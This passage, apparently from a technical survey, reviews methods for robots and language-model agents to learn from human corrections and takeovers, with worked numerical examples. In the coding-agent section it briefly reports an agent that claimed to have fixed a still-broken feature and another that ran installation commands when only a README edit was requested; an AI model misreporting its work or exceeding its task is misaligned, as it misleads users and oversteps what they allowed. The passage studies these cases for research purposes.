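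A neural network learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1 for the feature. FERL assumes that this value falls along each trace. To allow for unsteady hands, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the feature's value in place of the return. It compares every state in a trace with every later state, and also treats the feature as equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, give 7,500 comparisons. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to the list and returns to the original correction to work out the feature's weight.

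The team compared FERL with a method that learns a whole reward from demonstrations. They used a real robot arm and three tasks, each with one feature missing. FERL's reward was more accurate with every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer than the traces.

Twelve people unfamiliar with the method then taught three features to a simulated arm, with ten traces for each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the researchers' own, though a study this small could miss a real difference. Rewards built on these features still beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. But all twelve people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas a supervisor who has just grabbed the controls has to work out what bothered them.

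FERL requires much more from the delivery robot's supervisor than 1.2 seconds of steering. They would have to drive the robot into the puddle and out again about ten times, which is risky if the missing feature is ice. The robot also has to sense the difference between wet and dry ground. FERL's network received either the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects or the gripper's orientation. Accidental correlations made it difficult to train on both together. With inputs like these, the delivery robot could only learn to avoid the place where the puddle was.

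Traces can also fit two explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, put a cup next to a laptop and gave traces meant to teach an arm to avoid only the laptop. None of their four models learned this from movements of the arm, because moving away from the laptop also meant moving away from the cup.

Their solution is to replay the same robot movement while the person edits the scene. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup can't explain the change. One of the models then learned a feature close to the right one, while two others treated too wide an area as dangerous. The researchers provided the traces, so it is unknown whether ordinary users would choose useful edits. The delivery robot's supervisor could remove the cart from a simulated street and leave the puddle. If the original path is still unacceptable, the cart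 wasn't the reason for the correction.

### A missing feature or a moved object

A robot that asks for a new feature whenever its confidence is low may learn the same feature repeatedly. Suppose an arm learned to avoid a laptop while a vase stood on top of it, and somebody later moves the laptop. The arm has a suitable feature, but its training didn't establish whether that feature belongs to the laptop, the vase or the place.

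Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a test before the robot asks for help:

1. The robot receives a correction near the laptop's new position and finds that no feature explains it.
2. It shifts both its planned path and the corrected path to where the laptop used to be.
3. It calculates $\hat\beta$ again for each feature, using the shifted paths.
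4. If a feature now explains the correction, the robot moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, it asks the person to teach a new one.

In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, the correction at the laptop's new position changed neither feature's value. After the shift, the correction lowered the laptop feature's total along the path from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot therefore attached the laptop feature to the laptop, and the person didn't have to teach it anything.

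This one example shows that the procedure can work, but not how often it picks the right feature. Lourenço and colleagues assume that each correction concerns one feature and, in the basic version, that the robot knows which object moved and how far. To know that a puddle had dried up and formed elsewhere, the robot would need some way to detect puddles, which was the original problem.

### Attending to something irrelevant

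The opposite fault is a policy that responds to something it should ignore. A robot that practised with ceramic and metal mugs might crash when it has to fetch a glass one. The person sees the crash but has no reason to suspect the material. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, help the person find the cause with a counterfactual demonstration, which shows the robot succeeding in a slightly different scene. (This is Andi Peng, not the Peng who introduced Proxy Value Propagation.)

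After a failure, the person demonstrates the task once. A program then edits the scene and runs the policy on each edited version, looking for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the person did:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \text{number of properties changed by } \Delta \quad\text{such that}\quad |a_t^{\Delta} - a_t^h| < \epsilon \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the edit, $a_t^{\Delta}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene, and $a_t^h$ is the person's action. If changing glass to ceramic is enough for the robot to succeed, the person watches it do so with a ceramic mug and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program makes a copy of the demonstration for each other material available to it and retrains the policy on the copies, so one demonstration teaches the robot to ignore the material.

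People seem to need this help. In a pilot with five users, none identified the relevant properties better than chance from the failure alone. In the main experiment, 20 people gave 240 responses across three simulated settings, and counterfactuals significantly improved their accuracy in all three. The improvement was largest in a tabletop task with 29 shapes and 81 colours. When a property did matter to the assigned goal, such as the colour in "go to the blue object", participants correctly refused to dismiss it 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent of cases, retraining would teach the robot to ignore something important.

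Peng and colleagues used a program to supply the demonstrations that a real user would have to give. The method also needs a list of properties that might matter and an editor that can change them in the robot's images. If nobody had listed the colour of the paving, the method could not discover that the delivery robot brakes for red paving stones.

### Describing the feature in words

The supervisor could simply say, "Keep off the wet ground." In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose missing features and write code to compute them. The system then learned the feature weights from demonstrations. Because the model writes the code, the person doesn't have to give traces, but a system that can only add features can accumulate irrelevant ones.

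*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which also lets the language model broaden or remove a feature. After a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and drop an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The table gives scores from simple navigation tasks, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best.

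| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only add features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Can only remove features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One open-ended request to the language model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In a longer test with a simulated arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. Twelve people then typed corrections for three of the methods and rated FLEX significantly better than the other two at understanding what they meant.

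The tests suited a language model, though, because the goals were common-sense ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a candle away from paper. FLEX's developers say it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also uses the person's words only to choose features, so saying "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't increase the weight given to the laptop feature.

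Sometimes the robot can ask first. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot checks how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about that distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping a cup upright. The robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and requests demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot.

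Merker and colleagues' method considers every possible set of neglected features, so each added feature doubles the number of sets, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a billion for thirty. The list therefore has to be short, and they use a language model to favour features that people are likely to care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection to choose which comparisons to show people. It also starts from a list of candidate features, so neither robot will ask about wetness if it isn't on the list.

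### Whether pretrained models remove the problem

A large pretrained model makes it much less likely that wetness will be overlooked. FLEX used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models may also guess unusual preferences better. If the supervisor explains the takeover in words, a missing entry in the list is now fairly easy to fix.

When the supervisor says nothing, a longer list of features can hide the error. If each irrelevant feature has an independent 10 per cent chance of fitting a takeover, the chance that at least one fits is 27 per cent with three features and over 99 per cent with fifty. With the longer list, the robot will nearly always find an explanation, and its confidence will be high whether or not the explanation is right. Bobu and colleagues gave the same warning in 2020 about more expressive sets of goals, and their remedy was more data from more varied situations.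 A language model can favour plausible explanations, but a wrong explanation can also be plausible, such as "avoid the cart" when the supervisor steered around a cart for some other reason.

Some information also never reaches the model. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot that released objects too far above a surface because its depth measurements were wrong. A person could see the gap immediately, but it was hard to detect from the camera images. People also gave advice that depends on physical properties the images don't show, such as closing the gripper slowly so that a baseball wouldn't slip.

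Naming a missing feature helps only if the robot has data that can identify it. In FLEX's experiments, each object came with a text description of its properties, so the code could look up which objects were electronic. Ice on a pavement has no such label. If the supervisor says "ice", a language model can write a feature with that name, but the robot still needs a sensor reading that differs between icy and dry ground.

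## Imperfect corrections checked against task success

A delivery robot that can't detect ice may never work out why its supervisor steered left, but it can find out whether the parcel reached the door. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for every other step. With a discount of 0.99, a position 100 steps from the door has a value of about 0.37 if the robot drives well, and each step of delay lowers that by about 1 per cent. The robot can try what the supervisor did, try something else, and keep whichever gets the parcel there sooner. Most of the methods described so far don't check corrections against task success. RLIF, for instance, draws its only reward from the takeovers.

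How much the check is worth depends on how good people's corrections are.

### When people step in, and how well they drive

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied this before designing their learning method, Q-OIL. Eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. Each person supervised one training run per task. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of them.

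The team trained a strong policy for each task by reinforcement learning and used its value function, $V^*$, to judge both the robot and the people. By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good around a takeover as elsewhere, which suggests that people were not reacting to single mistakes. They usually stepped in after the value had levelled off or fallen for several steps, when the robot had stopped making progress.

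The human corrections were often poor. The team scored each action by dividing the number of steps the task would take after it by the number it would take after the best action, so 1 is perfect and higher scores are worse. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took control. The person's action was better than the robot's only 52 to 70 per cent of the time.

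Human corrections are probably imperfect partly because people take over in awkward positions they didn't create. They may also have a different plan from the robot's. An arm can grasp an object from the left or the right, and a supervisor who favours the left may steer the robot away from a workable approach on the right. A robot that copies such corrections can end up wavering between the two approaches.

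The same patterns appeared for all eight participants and every task, so the rule that RLIF's simulated supervisors followed, in which people react to one bad action at a time, doesn't describe these supervisors and therefore doesn't hold in general. Eight people are too few to show how common the patterns are among others, even with 200,000 steps of data. Participants also reportedly stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If their instructions used similar words, the instructions partly account for the link between takeovers and stalled progress. The 120-person timing study gives some independent support, since its participants also seemed to respond to how the robot had been moving.

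### A simulated supervisor that watches for progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simulated supervisor that measures progress as the change in value over the last $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

If $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, the simulated supervisor takes over with a fixed probability. Otherwise it takes over with a lower one.

The best fit to the human data had $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$. Because $\delta$ is negative, a robot meets the condition only if it loses a fair amount of progress within nine steps, so standing still isn't enough.

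On held-out human data, the progress model caught 61 per cent of the interventions, but only 17.5 per cent of those it predicted actually happened. A model based on single bad actions caught 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of its predictions were right. Random guessing scored about 8 per cent on both measures. The progress model therefore predicts individual takeovers poorly, though it is clearly the best of the three.

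Its main purpose is to help researchers choose between learning methods without recruiting people for every experiment. The team tested this by having four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total, and ranking the methods by final success. The ranking was the same when the progress model supervised the methods. Neither of the other models reproduced it, and the one based on single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it did with real people.

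Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match would be very unlikely if the order were random. But two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, and the human ranking is based on four people and two fairly easy tasks. Matching orders also don't show how large the gaps between methods are. The model looks useful for choosing which methods to test with people, but it doesn't replace those tests.

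### A bonus for corrected steps

If corrections are often poor, an agent should treat them as suggestions. Q-OIL does this by paying the robot a small bonus for doing what the person did, while the task reward decides whether it was a good idea in the long run. It works as follows:

1. The robot acts and the supervisor takes over at will. The system stores every step with its task reward $r_t$ and a bonus $b_t$, which is a small positive number if the person had control and 0 otherwise.
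2. A task critic learns from the task reward alone.
3. An optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step, but takes its estimate of everything afterwards from the task critic.
4. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. A cloning term with a weight of 0.1 also pulls it gently towards the corrections.

The update for the optimistic critic is

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + b_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s_{t+1},a)\big].$$

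Two critics are necessary because, with only one, each bonus would count as a future reward for all the steps before it, including the mistakes that led to the takeover. Suppose the delivery robot can drive straight at step 45 and deliver its parcel at step 145. If it drifts instead, the supervisor steers for twelve steps from step 60 and the parcel arrives at step 150. The bonus is 0.025 per corrected step, as in most of Q-OIL's experiments, and the discount is 0.99. The table shows the critics' values once they reflect the robot repeating the supervisor's steering by itself.

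| Action | Task critic | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at step 45 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Drift at step 45 | 0.348 | 0.592 | 0.348 |
| Steer left at step 60 | 0.405 | 0.689 | 0.430 |

A single critic rates drifting far above driving straight, because drifting leads to twelve bonuses. The robot would learn to head for the cart so that it could steer around it. Proxy Value Propagation has a similar weakness: once the robot can escape from trouble, the steps that lead into it are rated well. In Q-OIL, the bonus raises the value of steering left at step 60 but doesn't affect the choice at step 45, where driving straight is still rated slightly higher.

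A bonus of 0.025 on a value of 0.405 offsets about six steps of delay. If the robot finds a response at step 60 that delivers the parcel seven steps sooner than the supervisor's steering would, the optimistic critic therefore assigns the robot's response a higher value.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus causes no lasting bias, because takeovers become rare as the robot improves and the corrected steps become a tiny share of the training data. This is probably roughly true, but each stored correction keeps its bonus and the cloning term has a fixed weight, so a robot could keep slightly favouring an old correction where it has little other data.

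The experiments support using two critics. With both critics, average success in simulation hardly changed for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. In a small grid world, the bonus spread to all the squares the single-critic agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to its goal.

### Q-OIL with people and real arms

In the 48 runs with real supervisors and simulated arms, Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions. Other experiments used simulated supervisors of varying skill. When the supervisor always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, as one would expect from a method designed to handle bad corrections.

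One person then supervised a physical robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Within the same number of steps, Q-OIL reached success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other reinforcement learning methods did, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also had about 90 per cent more successful attempts per thousand steps.

For the two-armed tasks, the team started with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned the VLA on 25 demonstrations per task and froze it. A small network then learned to adjust the VLA's movements, using either Q-OIL or the same method without the bonus.

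| Two-armed task | Full success without the bonus | Full success with Q-OIL | Share of training steps under human control, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25%, 18% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 24%, 11% |

Both versions learned the first half of each task, and the difference came from the harder second half. The difference on the bottle task, measured over 30 test attempts, is too large to be luck in testing. The coffee result covers only ten attempts, with seven successes against three. The team appears to have trained each version once per task, so either result could partly reflect a lucky training run.

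### Putting corrections in the replay data

Reinforcement learning can use corrections without any bonus. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, which simply gives corrected steps a larger place in the training data. (Jianlan Luo also led the work on RLIF.)

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of past steps. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and adds human corrections as they occur. The second collects every step taken during training, both the robot's own and the corrections. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store.

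Suppose the first store holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 2,000 corrected steps, and the second holds 18,000 of the robot's own steps and the same 2,000 corrected steps. A batch of 256 contains on average 64 demonstration steps, 115 of the robot's own steps and 77 corrected steps. Corrections make up 10 per cent of the online steps but 30 per cent of the batch.

The robot's critic learns that a correction was good only if the correction led to success, which an image classifier detects. To train the classifier, an operator spends about five minutes collecting some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. Because later rewards count for less, training also pushes the robot to become faster than the person who corrected it.

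Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of interventions for both. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 h |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 26% | 100% | 2.5 h |
| Press a cable into a clip | 95% | 100% | 1.25 h |
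| Fit a panel to a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 2 h |
| Fit a timing belt over two pulleys | 2% | 100% | 6 h |

HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent on the other tasks as well. Across all the tasks, it averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Without corrections, even with 200 demonstrations, success was 48 per cent for the memory card and zero for the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned nothing on the three tasks where the team tested this. It seems that people helped the robot succeed often enough to learn from its successes, and that the reward then let it improve on what they had shown.

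But the robot can also get credit for the person's success. Luo and colleagues warn supervisors against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early on, because the critic then overestimates values and training becomes unstable.

HIL-SERL did much worse in Teegavarapu and colleagues' human study. It failed to learn either simulated task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, and it needed far more help than Q-OIL. The step limit may explain much of this. When the only reward comes at the end, the critic's value estimates have to spread back from a success before they can reflect a useful correction, whereas Q-OIL's bonus takes effect immediately. On one physical task, the team gave the competing methods extra steps so that they would succeed at all.

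### Corrections alongside the robot's own attempts

Constant small updates are harder with a VLA because it has billions of parameters and the probabilities of its movements are often hard to calculate. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) instead collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model and repeat. Physical Intelligence, which built the model, calls the method Recap and describes three stages: demonstrations, coaching with corrections, and practice.

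After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. Every step costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty at the end. The value of a state during a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. A separate network learns to predict this value from all the data. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps is how much better it went than predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

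Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs another 300 steps to finish. Fifty steps later, it predicts 230 more. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the prediction fell by 70 steps while the robot took only 50. If the network still predicted 280 more, the advantage would be −30.

The system marks each movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. The VLA trains on all the movements, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the mark is always set to positive, so the VLA produces the kind of movement associated with good progress. The VLA can therefore train on bad attempts without learning to repeat them.

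Task success or failure can affect how the system labels the robot's own actions, but it always marks human corrections positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also say that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A correction that took the robot backwards, as 30 per cent did in the Q-OIL study, would still be marked positive.

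The trained robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Learning from attempts on the robot more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

None of these results shows how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues' robot folded 50 per cent more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of training without corrections. Also without corrections, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, while its own attempts improve details such as speed. That division is sensible,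 but they didn't train the same task with and without corrections.

### Who gets the credit for a success

If the delivery robot's parcel arrives after a takeover, the driving from steps 45 to 59 shouldn't get credit for the success, even though it was part of the run. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this with HABC, a method that records who was in control. It assigns the run's outcome only to steps that the current policy drove after the last takeover, or to every step if nobody took over.

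| Steps | Driver | Treatment in HABC if the parcel arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | Robot | No outcome |
| 60–71 | Supervisor | No outcome; the policy copies the actions |
| 72 to delivery | Robot | Success |

HABC then weights the robot's successful steps using two estimates. Viability $p$ is the probability that the robot will finish the task from its present state, and efficiency is minus the number of steps it still needs. Let $A_v$ be the change in viability over one step, measured in log-odds, and $A_e$ the gain in efficiency minus the one step spent. The weight is

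$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)A_v + pA_e\big).$$

When success is unlikely, the weight depends mostly on whether the step raised the probability of success, $p$. For example, a step that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and makes normal progress gets a weight of about 1.8. When success is likely, speed matters more. At $p = 0.95$, a step that makes no progress and leaves $p$ unchanged gets a weight of about 0.26. Steps labelled as failures get a weight of zero, so the policy doesn't copy them, but they still help train the viability estimate.

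At first, the policy copies every correction with a weight of 1. Once the viability estimate is partly trained, HABC can apply the same formula to corrections and give less weight to those that didn't help. The average weight of corrections stayed close to 1, so by these estimates most of them were about as useful as expected.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC with a two-armed robot on three tasks involving soft objects. All methods started from the same VLA, fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations per task. The middle column shows success after 300 more attempts, and the last column shows the best version after further training.

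| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC after three rounds | Best later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and put in a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Fill a snack bag and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column is the fairer measure because the competing methods had the same training budget at that point. HABC beat all of them there. Copying corrections without using outcomes lowered success below the starting level on two of the three tasks. Adding the efficiency estimate shortened successful attempts on every task.

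The experiments don't isolate the effect of the credit rule, because the versions that used it also weighted the robot's steps differently. The operator also usually finished the task after taking over, which left no later robot steps to label, so most of the outcome labels must have come from attempts without a takeover.

The operator also let about half of the failing attempts run to failure. This gave the viability estimate examples of failure, which it wouldn't get from a supervisor who rescued every attempt. Liu and colleagues suspected that constant rescues made reinforcement learning do badly on their recordings in the Sirius experiments. HABC's rule would have made the shortage of failure examples worse, since it doesn't label a mistake as a failure if someone else repaired it. A delivery company can't let robots hit carts to collect data, so it would need harmless failures or a simulator.

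### Corrections that begin with a fumble

Some robots are so hard to control that the first seconds of a takeover are reliably bad. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot with dexterous hands that an operator controls by moving their own body while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Before taking over, the operator tries to match the robot's posture, but the match is never exact, and the operator can't feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back or spend a while adjusting.

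ROVE therefore divides an attempt into the robot's own driving, the adaptation stage in which the operator adjusts to taking over, and the recovery. As in Recap, each step carries a penalty of 1 and a failure carries a much larger one. ROVE also applies the failure penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, even if the operator goes on to finish the task. If the delivery robot's supervisor needed five steps to get used to the controls, the penalty would come at the end of those steps instead of at the takeover, so both the drift and the fumbling would precede it and only the useful part of the correction would follow.

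Without discounting, this penalty would by itself count just as much against the forty-five good steps at the start. ROVE reduces this effect by estimating value optimistically, giving more weight to results that were better than expected. Suppose half the recorded attempts from some state lead to a return of −100 and half to −600. The ordinary average is −350. If errors from better-than-expected results count nine times as much as the others, the estimate is −150. A state therefore keeps a fairly high value if other attempts from it went well, even if one went badly.

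The optimistic estimate is also trained on videos of people doing the task with their own hands, which show recoveries that the robot's data lacks. These videos can be used because the estimate is computed from states, without the robot actions that produced them. ROVE then marks the 30 per cent of movements with the highest advantage as positive, whether the robot or the person made them. A poor human correction can therefore be marked negative, unlike in Recap.

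Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent for putting bread in a toaster. ROVE succeeded more often on average than a version of Recap that used the same robot data and marked everything after the adaptation stage as positive. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot had picked up the operators' hesitation. Together with HABC's results, this is fairly good evidence that copying mediocre corrections can make a competent robot worse.

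The evidence for where to put the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover gave 50 per cent success on the whiteboard, compared with 80 per cent for the standard version. But advantages in that test were also calculated over more future steps, which had lowered success to 65 per cent on its own. Moving the penalty accounts for the other 15 points, a difference of three attempts out of 20, which could easily be chance.

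### How strongly a correction should count

A method can also adjust the influence of each correction as the robot improves. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, push the policy towards the person's action and away from the action it replaced, with a strength that depends on the critic. If $a_p$ is the person's action and $\tilde a$ is what the current policy would do, the strength aims for

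$$\beta(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big).$$

The push weakens as the robot catches up with the person, but it never disappears. If the only reward is 1 for success, the two values can differ by little more than 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even a correction that the critic rates as useless pushes the robot more than a third as hard as an excellent one.

A correction can also be dependable in one respect and careless in another. The delivery robot's supervisor may always steer left by about the same amount but brake differently each time. In Zhao, Yan and colleagues' *BEE* (2026), a network learns to predict both how a person would change the VLA's proposed movement and how much such changes vary in each direction. The policy then pays for departing from the predicted correction in proportion to

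$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted correction in direction $j$, $\sigma_j$ is its usual variation and $D$ is the number of directions. If steering varies by 0.05 and braking by 0.2, a departure of 0.1 adds 16 times as much to the sum when it is in the steering. The robot can thus experiment with the brakes while it stays close to the supervisor's steering.

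On three physical tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91 per cent success, compared with 58 per cent for RLT, a method that also trains a small policy on top of a frozen VLA but treats all directions alike. Supervisors were in control for 31 per cent of BEE's training and 49 per cent of RLT's. RLT reached 97 per cent on one task with about three times the data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster. BEE can also be misled by corrections that are consistent but wrong. If a supervisor always swerves too hard, BEE would keep the robot closest to the supervisor's actions where those actions are wrong.

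### When success should not overrule the person

All these methods assume that the reward measures what the supervisor cares about. Mo and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. They rewarded an arm for pressing a bell, and supervisors guided it to press from above. A policy trained without the supervisors' preferences still learned to press the bell, but it often moved sideways close to the surface. This risked knocking the bell over, but the reward didn't penalize the movement as long as the bell rang.

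The same could happen with the ice, even if the delivery robot had a sensor for it. Suppose going around the ice takes 20 extra steps, while crossing it makes the robot fall and fail one time in twenty. From 100 steps away, the value of crossing is about 0.35 and the value of going around is 0.30. Q-OIL's bonus of 0.025 raises the value of going around only to 0.32, so the robot learns to cross the ice and treats the supervisor's caution as a poor correction. A penalty of 2 for an immediate fall would lower the value of crossing to about 0.25 and reverse the choice, but somebody would have to know the penalty was needed.

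## Corrections given to language-model agents

A person supervising a language-model agent can type the reason for a correction, whereas a supervisor who steers a delivery robot around ice can't give it the reason through the controls. The agent's language model chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a web page, then reads the result and chooses the next action. The state is everything the agent can read when it chooses an action, including the conversation so far.

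*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, contains several kinds of intervention. One user kept the overall goal but pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. Another undid the agent's work and asked for a completely different approach. A third sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it. A fourth had asked for a change to a README file, and when the agent started running installation commands, the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. This was the closest equivalent to grabbing a robot's controls.

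Users can also edit the result, and an agent can then learn to copy the edited version. However, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that users may only partly improve a text. In that case, it is safer to treat the original and the edit as a preference pair.

Either way, both versions exist in full, whereas the delivery robot never carried out the rest of its original action. But users of these agents can also fix mistakes without telling the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, covers only the problems that developers visibly corrected. The logs don't include small errors that developers fixed in their own editor, so the absence of a correction is no more reliable as a sign of approval here than it is with the delivery robot.

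### What a complaint leaves unsaid

People correcting an agent often say what is wrong without saying what they want. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from *SWE-chat* and found 331 that corrected or clarified something. Of these, 178 named a fault, and 135 of those 178 gave no requirement for the result. The agent still has to infer the goal from such a message, though it gets more information than it would from twelve steps of steering.

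LiveAsset infers requirements from the original result, the correction and the revised result. In one example, an agent drafts a review of a hair styler, and the user asks how the product helps on busy mornings. The revised draft explains that drying and styling at once removes a step from the routine. Comparing the drafts suggests that a review should connect features to the user's routine, a requirement the user's question didn't state. When the user then objects to an invented claim about saving ten minutes, LiveAsset keeps the first requirement and adds a second, to leave a placeholder when the time saved is unknown.

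It stores each inferred intent as an explanation of the context and reason, a list of checkable requirements, and facts such as "the user has not timed this styler". The explanation helps decide whether the requirements apply. If $q$ is a later request and $y$ is what the agent does about it, the aim is

$$\alpha_j(q,y) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta_j(q,y) = 1 \quad\text{for every intent } j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is 1 if the intent applies and $\beta_j$ is 1 if the agent has fulfilled it. A correction shows that at least one intent applied and went unfulfilled, but not necessarily which one.

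When a new request arrives, LiveAsset finds similar past situations and gives the agent their intents. A checker, another language-model call, then reviews each reply before the user sees it. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable, and sends the reply back for revision if any are unmet. The revisions stop when nothing is unmet or when another attempt brings no improvement.

All the corrections in the experiments came from simulated users, which were programs that had access to each task's scoring criteria and revealed requirements a few at a time. Liu and colleagues compared LiveAsset with other ways of storing the same corrections, including giving the agent a full record of the earlier conversations. The table shows scores out of 100 for two models. The first three rows give the share of learned requirements that the agent met when it repeated the tasks, and the last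 two give performance on changed tasks.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna, full record | GPT-6 Luna, LiveAsset | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, full record | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and reports | 80.1 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| Shopping and travel advice | 88.1 | 95.4 | 88.5 | 94.3 |
| Ordering and booking | 78.9 | 89.8 | 76.1 | 97.2 |
| Changed office tasks | 93.3 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 86.6 |
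| Changed procedures | 85.7 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 88.4 |

With no record, the agents met between 11 and 38 per cent of the requirements on the repeated tasks. LiveAsset clearly helped on those tasks and beat three established tools for storing memories, skills or rules. On changed tasks it was hardly better than the full record, and with DeepSeek it was 9 points worse on one test. Agents with the full record also completed more tasks in the shopping and travel test. LiveAsset therefore seems better at making an agent follow known requirements than at helping it work out what they imply for other tasks.

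Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When it learned without the surrounding replies, tool results and files, requirement satisfaction fell by 2 to 9 points, so seeing the results before and after a correction helps. The checker had failed to notice most of the requirements that stayed unmet after checking.

### Rules supplied at the relevant decision

A stored correction is useful only if it reaches the agent before the mistake. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) turns each chain of related corrections into a short command with a trigger. To find the trigger, a language model searches the log for the point where knowing the command would have prevented the mistake. For the delivery robot, this would mean tracing the takeover at step 60 back to the start of the drift.

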